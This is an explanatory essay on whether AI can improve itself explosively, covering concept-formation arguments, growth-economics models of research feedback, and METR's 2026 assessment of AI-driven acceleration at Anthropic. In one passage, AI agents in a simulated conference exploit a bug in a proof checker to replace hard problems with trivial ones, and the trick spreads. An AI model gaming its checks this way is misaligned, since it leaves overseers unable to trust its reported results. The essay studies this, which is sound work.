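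One real model now resembles these imagined ones. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before the end of 1930. Asked about 2026, it predicted iron railways across the continent and steamships that take ten days between London and New York. It also rated a second world war as unlikely. This is weak evidence for the barrier, because talkie is much smaller than the leading models, many people in 1930 would have given similar answers, and forecasting is a different task from forming a scientific concept.

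Better tests are possible. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested checking whether a model asks the right questions about a recent discovery it could not have learned about. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) places models in an unfamiliar system of physics, so they cannot pass by recalling a textbook, as they might with ordinary physics questions. The test has separate stages for inferring the laws, stating them, making predictions and reviewing the work, so an examiner can see where the reasoning fails.

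In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to a set of axioms, followed by logical deduction from them. Zahavy argues that AI has mastered induction, the finding of patterns in data, and is rapidly getting better at deduction, but lacks abduction, the invention of an explanation. Einstein had few observations that called for general relativity, so he could not have reached it by finding patterns in a large body of data.

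According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He also thinks a model could probably derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. The hard part, in his view, is inventing a cause that nobody has put into words. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the claim that language models cannot reason. It also points to LeCun's remedy, since a system with a good model of the physical world could try out causes that no text describes.

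In *The Atomic Human* (2024), Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, offers a reason why people form abstractions. They can think much more than they can say. He puts human communication at around 2,000 bits a minute, while computers exchange billions. A person must therefore compress a thought into a few words and rely on the listener's similar experience to fill in the rest. A word such as "force" lets one person convey in a second what would take hours to describe case by case. Machines that can copy their data to each other in full don't need to compress it this way. On this account, the fast sharing that Genewein and colleagues count among the advantages of digital minds also removes a reason to form concepts.

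However, limited memory creates a similar pressure to slow communication, because it forces a neural network to compress what it learns. Engineers could also restrict the messages between AI systems if that proved useful. If Zahavy is right, compression would still not be enough to produce new concepts.

Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question. They suggest that it might limit each AI system to about the human level, while large groups of systems could still go far beyond that level. Overcoming the barrier directly might require AI to learn through interaction with the physical world, and it would then form new concepts no faster than experiments could test them.

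### Who supplies the goals

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. A loop needs a signal that separates better results from worse ones, and something to change that signal when it stops being useful. In present systems, people do most of this work by choosing the task and writing the tests. A training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that passed. Salvaggio accepts that this explains real gains in coding and mathematics, but doubts that it extends to deciding what to work on.

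He compares a closed loop to a microphone too near its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it is only noise. Many copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 conference. The agents handled the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses and at abandoning failed approaches. The experiment covered only two research questions, so it is an early indication at most.

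Human scientists also receive goals from teachers and funders, so being given a goal does not prevent original work. The difference, according to Salvaggio, is that a good scientist may realise that the question was wrong. If AI cannot do this, a self-improving system may run well for a while and then need a person to redirect it, so the "self" that improves would be the model together with the company that runs it.

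### A proof against learning from data

The boldest claim comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, who say they have proved that building human-like AI is computationally intractable. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so their target is learning from data and not computers as such. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program, below a certain size, for which

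$$P(\text{human-like response}) \ge g + \epsilon$$

The left-hand side is the chance that the program, given a random situation, does something a person might do there. On the right, $g$ is the success rate of random guessing and $\epsilon$ is a small margin above it. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, $g$ is 5 per cent, and the program needs to do only slightly better than that. Each situation takes up to $n$ bits to describe, so a larger $n$ allows more complicated situations. The method must find such a program with reasonable probability. The proof is by contradiction.

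1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, one gets examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either some small, efficient program gets every answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that this problem is intractable, which means that the work grows too fast with $n$ for any realistic computer.
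3. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could give it the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat guessing, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second.
4. This would solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such learning method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, and that today's systems seem human-like only because people don't test them hard enough.

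Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the third step. That step requires a method that works on any data a computer could efficiently generate, whereas Dr Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. With human behaviour replaced by ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, the same mathematics "proves" that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, which computers have done since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

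The proof therefore shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. To repair it, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, show that this behaviour is hard to learn, and allow for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method good at some kinds of data. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible, but the objection defeats the theorem as a claim about AI. Even a repaired theorem would be about imitating people, and a machine could form useful concepts without behaving like a person.

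### Arguments against any computer

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will have human-level intelligence, whether or not it uses machine learning. They reason that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does. By a complex system they mean one whose parts and interactions keep changing with the context and which can enter states of a kind it has never been in before. They think machine learning does not avoid this problem because it needs a representative sample, and the past of such a system does not represent its future.

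The usual objection is that AI does not have to model the brain, just as an aircraft does not have to model a bird. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a general intelligence must cope with conversation and social life, which are complex systems too. But coping may not require exact prediction. A weather model can simulate realistic weather even though no computer can forecast the weather on a particular day next year. People deal with new situations using unrepresentative experience, so at least one physical system can do it. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a computer could not do the same.

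The physicist Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematical understanding is not computation. His argument starts from Gödel's theorem, which applies to any formal system $F$, a set of axioms and rules, that can express arithmetic and never proves anything false. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement $G$ that $F$ cannot prove. If $F$ captured everything a mathematician could establish, and the mathematician knew that $F$ never proves anything false, the mathematician could see that $G$ is true. But $F$ cannot prove $G$, so it did not capture everything after all. Penrose suggests that the brain relies on unknown physics that no computer can simulate.

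Critics reply that the argument shows only that a mathematician cannot both be equivalent to $F$ and know that $F$ is sound. A mathematician's brain could follow a program far too long and untidy for anyone to verify. The program might also be unsound, since mathematicians make mistakes. On the physics, Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the delicate quantum states Penrose needs would last less than a trillionth of a second in the brain, far too briefly to affect nerve firing. Penrose's supporters dispute the assumptions behind that figure. His view is possible, but it depends on new physics and a contested reading of Gödel.

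### Trial and error, universal prediction and recombination

Defenders of the present approach have three main replies. One is that AI no longer learns only by imitation. A system that tries things and checks the results can find solutions that were in none of its human examples. In a 2016 match, AlphaGo played a winning move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 games. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve in a similar way, by using extra computing power to produce better answers and then training on those answers.

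This answers the charge of mere imitation, but it depends on the check. It is easy to check who won a game of Go, but a new concept may have no obvious advantage at first. When Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, it predicted the planets no better overall than Ptolemy's, so a check that measured only accuracy would have scored it no higher. Systems can also exploit flaws in the check. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly, although some agents tried to report it.

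Universal prediction theory, on which Hutter's ideal agent AIXI rests, provides a more abstract reply. It comes from Ray Solomonoff, whose predictor considers every possible program and favours short ones, as AIXI does. He proved that, for a sequence of zeros and ones,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

$M_t$ is the probability the predictor gives to the next digit being 1, $\mu_t$ is the true probability, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's squared errors add up to less than 350 over an endless sequence, so its probabilities must get very close to the true ones. Nobody has to give the predictor any concepts, because its hypotheses already include, for example, a program that expresses whatever regularity physicists describe with the word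 "force".

The theorem shows that learning from data has no barrier in principle, provided that a computer could simulate the process behind the data, which Penrose denies. In practice, no computer could try every program, since there are about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits alone. Genewein and colleagues note that real systems need inductive biases to narrow the search, and that the wrong biases impose limits that extra computing power cannot remove. They infer that continued progress will in practice need new methods as well as more computing power. The theorem does not establish whether today's neural networks have biases suited to finding new concepts.

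The last reply is that much human innovation comes from recombining existing ideas, which is the first of Boden's three kinds of creativity. The Wrights, for example, drove their propellers with chains like those on the bicycles they built, and treated a propeller as a rotating wing. If recombination is enough for most inventions, language models may already have much of what they need. This reply doesn't explain where the existing ideas came from, since somebody had to form the concept of lift before anyone could combine it with an engine.

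AI systems might still improve themselves a great deal by recombining existing ideas. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the recent gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An AI system that could find only the small changes would still speed up AI research. Nobody knows how long researchers could keep finding such changes without another breakthrough as large as the transformer.

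## Whether AI progress speeds itself up

Even an AI system that could find only small improvements might help researchers find the next ones sooner. Whether that help builds into an intelligence explosion depends on two opposing effects. Better AI lets a company do more research, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. A standard equation from growth economics shows when each effect is stronger. In November 2026, an outside group published a detailed assessment of the pace of progress inside one leading AI company.

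### More research against harder ideas

Let $A$ be the quality of a company's software, measured by how much its AI systems can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Its growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

- $R$ is research effort.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is the return on that effort. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice the effort brings progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, twice the effort brings only about 1.4 times the speed, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
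- $\beta$ (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves the speed that the same effort can produce.
- $c$ is a constant that sets the units.

While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. If it grows at a steady rate $n$, progress settles at the rate $\lambda n/\beta$. At that rate, the extra staff exactly offset new ideas becoming harder to find, as in Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips.

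Now suppose that AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as good, the same computers can do twice as much research, so $R$ rises in step with $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. If the two are equal, software improves by the same percentage each year. If $\lambda$ is smaller, progress slows down even though machines do all the work, so full automation is not enough by itself to cause an explosion. (The hyperbolic growth that Thorstad criticises is the case where $\lambda-\beta$ is 1.)

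The size of the difference matters as much as its sign. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and $\lambda-\beta$ is positive, an endless series of doublings would take

$$\frac{1}{1-2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}} \text{ years}$$

| $\lambda-\beta$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for endless doublings |
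|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.07 times | 13.9 years | No limit |
| 0 | The same | 10 years | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years | About 15 years |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | About 3.4 years |

With a difference of 0.1, progress accelerates, but the tenth doubling still takes more than six months. With a difference of 0.5, the tenth doubling takes 16 days.

No real system would reach the end of either series, because software quality would then be infinite. Practical limits would apply much earlier. In the faster case, the fifth doubling takes three months, which is about how long a large training run takes today, and the nineteenth takes 17 hours. Any chip presumably also has a best possible program, and $\beta$ would rise as researchers approached it. The equation is therefore useful only for the early doublings. Even so, four doublings would make the software 16 times as good,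 and in the faster case they would take about two and a half years.

There is little data on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, so researchers usually estimate their ratio, $\lambda/\beta$. A ratio above 1 means acceleration. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated it at a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, but with wide margins of error. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. All these estimates come from periods when people wrote the software, and the values may differ once AI does the work.

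### Experiments need chips

So far the calculation has treated research as if it were only thinking. AI researchers must also test their ideas by training models, and an AI system that can supply a million extra thinkers cannot supply the chips for their experiments. Economists often combine two such inputs in what they call a Cobb-Douglas function:

$$R = L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, human or artificial, $K$ is the computing power for experiments, and $\alpha$ (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a company that quadruples its labour without adding computing power only doubles its research effort.

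If labour rises in step with software quality while $K$ stays fixed, progress accelerates only when $\alpha\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. When labour and chips are equally important, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so $\lambda/\beta$ has to be above 2 rather than above 1, which is much harder to achieve. In the table's fast case, where $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ratio is exactly 2 and growth is steady rather than explosive. In the slow case, where $\lambda$ is still 1 but $\beta$ is 0.9, each doubling takes about 1.3 times as long as the last.

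Better software might relax this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If a new algorithm lets researchers train a test model with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips can run ten times as many tests, and $K$ in effect rises with $A$. The original condition then applies again. This works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but some effects appear only in large ones, and those experiments must grow as the best models do. The AI researchers also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

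AI progress can also feed itself more slowly through sales, because more revenue lets companies buy more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay written before the outside assessment, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Part of that acceleration reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company sped up.

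For $R$ to rise fully in step with $A$, AI must also do all the research. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research cannot go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge the speed of AI research mostly from what companies chose to publish. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then got an unusual amount of access to Anthropic. It published its findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

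The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods, computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and surveys of employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

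METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives the rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can usually complete on METR's tests. If a developer's models gained ten points a year, that length would double twice a year. At 1.9 times that rate, it would double nearly four times a year.

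The result depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi points out that with only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. This is much harder to argue when the unreleased models are included.

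METR tried other analyses and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of about 1.9 times.

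Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that guess from the public version, but kept METR's statement that it was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The pace picked up in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code for hours at a time. This timing suggests that AI contributed, but METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the date alone cannot show how much AI contributed.

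AI mostly assisted human researchers. One researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This changes how research works, but people still supply the ideas, and testing each one takes computing power. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

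Employees gave much larger figures for their own gains. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, the median reported gain in the value of people's work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubted even that. Anthropic's staff have better models than most workers, so the difference between the surveys could be partly real.

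### What the redactions cost

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the decision by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that other companies could learn from them how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the removal leaves outsiders with METR's conclusion and only part of the argument for it. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

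How far to trust the conclusion therefore depends partly on METR's independence. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, thezvi notes that the METR team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

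### Reasons to doubt the factor of two

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Naam prefers a third explanation, that Anthropic was catching up. A company in that position can use methods its competitors have already shown to work, so it may move fast without any new source of speed. The economist Karthik Tadepalli went through public data expecting to weaken METR's result but, according to Rodriguez, came away convinced. Still, 1.4 is probably the safer figure for the AI industry as a whole.

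The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but for a different reason. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Once he allows for that jump, the remaining rise is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This fits METR's finding about training compute, since one large run can lift one model even if the long-term trend in computing power has not changed. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one that Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may be right, but readers can see only the published evidence, which is what Ord's objection concerns.

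METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). There is good reason to think that automatically graded tests overstate AI's abilities. In March 2026, a study listed in METR's *Notes* found that human maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software benchmark on which the Darwin Gödel Machine improved.

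However, a test can overstate how good a model is without overstating how fast it improves. If maintainers would also have rejected half of the passing changes a year ago, excluding those changes leaves the rate of progress the same. The factor of two is too high only if the gap between tests and real work has been widening. Tests can also miss progress. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in AI's mathematics scores, even while AI was solving famous open problems.

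### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If the factor of two is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) gives a three-step argument for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not read the unredacted report.

1. A model's abilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms. If the first grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Suppose that they used to supply half of it. Their half must then become three times as large for the total to double. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.
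2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas function that gives them equal weight, a company with no extra chips needs four times the labour to double its research effort and nine times to triple it.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary labour has grown further. Cotra puts it at perhaps ten times the old amount, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

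She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's employees report. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the calculation is very sensitive to the weights in the second step. If labour accounted for 70 per cent of research effort and chips for 30, a 2.5-fold gain in algorithms would need less than four times the labour. With the weights reversed, it would need about 21 times as much.

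The third step also implies, under a wider range of assumptions, that a one-time increase in AI's help would speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose that AI doubled the pace of software progress overnight and that the size of its help then stayed the same. New ideas would become harder to find faster than the company's normal hiring could offset, and the pace would fall back. If software had been tripling in efficiency every year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were both 1, the pace after one year would be only 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic seems to have kept up a faster rate for about a year, so the help from AI has probably been growing throughout that time.

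That still doesn't show that $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. AI's help can grow because the models get better or because people hand over more of the work to them, and they can hand over the work only once. As a company moves from almost no automation to full automation, its research effort increases greatly and its progress speeds up, even if new ideas are getting harder to find too fast for the loop to sustain itself afterwards.

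METR looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, chips or ideas for better algorithms, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. The detailed analysis is among the material that Anthropic removed.

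### The line Anthropic drew for itself

Anthropic's safety commitments depend partly on whether the factor is above or below two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promises certain safety measures when its models reach certain abilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions. Progress in capabilities must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

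Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the updated threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. The public wording was therefore accurate about the central estimate but omitted how close it was to two.

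METR reviewed the report alongside its own assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

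This was METR's second disagreement with Anthropic on the subject in six months. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. METR judged the report's staff survey too small and coarse to reveal much about the level of risk, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. By October, METR thought such an acceleration was happening.

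Anthropic's position then changed quickly. Early in November, in a filing for its stock-market flotation, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated in a later filing that it had met the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. Meeting the threshold commits the company to expensive security work, which gives it a reason not to announce this, but a company about to sell shares also benefits from appearing to make rapid progress. Its announcement therefore adds less to METR's finding than a second measurement by a disinterested party would.

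### Signs that the loop is still weak

A company can move twice as fast because of AI and still need more people and more chips to keep up that pace. In a note METR published on 22 July 2026, before its assessment of Anthropic, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research. The paper also examines whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

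Anthropic's automation index, published in September, measures how much of the work has been handed over to AI. The share that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness because the index measures those same models. Even if the ratings are right, they track the handover of work to AI and cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating once the handover was complete.

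Code output at Anthropic is another possible indicator. The company reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day to its systems as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. The gap between the two figures shows how little can be inferred from the volume of code, much of which may not have been worth writing when people had to write it.

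Naam objected in September that AI had raised the level of research output without raising its rate of growth. If AI makes everyone twice as productive and nothing else changes, output doubles once and then grows at the same rate as before. His evidence was OpenAI's published monthly figures, from January to July, on how often its AI succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths.

He returned to the question in November, after METR's report, with newer data from OpenAI and similar figures from Google. On real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of tasks AI could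 do at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend and the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted.

This is the best public evidence against a rapid explosion, because it concerns the work that would have to speed up. But it has weaknesses. Researchers probably give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. A system that often fails at long tasks can also be very useful if its failures are easy to spot and it can try again. And the data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's finding is about Anthropic, which has published nothing comparable. Naam calls that secrecy irresponsible in a company that says AI will soon double its rate of progress.

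He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The only explanation METR ruled out was faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI, so their result is hard to reconcile with METR's figure of 80 per cent but doesn't refute it.

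### A measurement that would decide it

More test scores of the current kind will not settle whether the loop sustains itself. The best models have little room left to improve on these tests, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Scores also cannot separate the effect of better AI from the effect of greater resources when a company is hiring staff and buying chips.

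An experiment could separate them, similar to the swap test that Chen and colleagues proposed for self-improving programs but with teams of researchers in place of programs. A company would give two equally skilled teams the same number of chips for three months and ask them to make its best current model more efficient. One team would use the newest AI system and the other would use last year's. An outside group would measure the improvements on fresh tasks, including messy ones. The company would also need results from the same experiment a year earlier, when last year's system was the newest.

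Suppose that a team using last year's system improved efficiency by 10 per cent last year but manages only 8 per cent now. The drop shows how much harder it has become to find improvements. If the team using the newest system achieves 12 per cent, better AI has more than made up for that difficulty, and progress is accelerating without extra people or chips. If it achieves 9 per cent, AI is helping, but progress would slow unless the company kept adding resources. One such result could be luck, so the company would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

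## Whether AI systems can reason and work without human direction

AI can speed up research considerably while people still choose the experiments and step in when the AI fails, which is roughly how METR found it being used at Anthropic. As long as people do this work, the pace of research depends partly on them. To remove that limit, an AI system would have to work through unfamiliar problems by itself for days or weeks and notice when it was on the wrong track. There is much stronger evidence that today's systems can do this with puzzles than with research.

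### How a reasoning model works

An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. Each step is easy enough to get right without further working, and the text already written serves as working memory. The model usually writes more steps for harder problems, and so does more computing.

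Developers train this habit through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method Salvaggio describes. The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to grade the steps. The model checks results and goes back after contradictions more often because doing so tends to produce right answers.

People disagree about whether AI models reason when they solve a problem in steps. A step is an inference if it follows from the earlier ones and the answer depends on it. The same method would then also work on a problem that looks different but has the same structure. Critics suspect that models instead match patterns, reproducing the steps of solved problems that resemble the new one. Inference and pattern-matching can produce identical text on a familiar problem.

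Mathematics tests are hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, using the same total number of tokens for each. When the ordinary models could make several attempts, they did about as well on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. They fell behind on problems from a 2024 American competition and further behind on the 2025 one. The widening gap might mean that reasoning helps most on hard problems, or that some of the older problems had leaked into the training data. People found the 2025 competition easier than the 2024 one, but the models did worse on it, which may point to leakage.

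### Four puzzles and a collapse

To avoid this problem, Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. They used a simulator to check every move. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is also there.

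On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the puzzle and the model, both kinds failed almost every time. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. A model given the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi still failed at about the same size.

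Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused reasoning with typing. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The reply makes three main points:

- Some of the river puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across, yet the scoring counted these cases as failures.
- Long answers may not fit. At about ten tokens a move, a list of moves for 13 disks exceeds the 64,000 tokens that the models could write.
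- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models usually got it right. This was a preliminary test with few trials.

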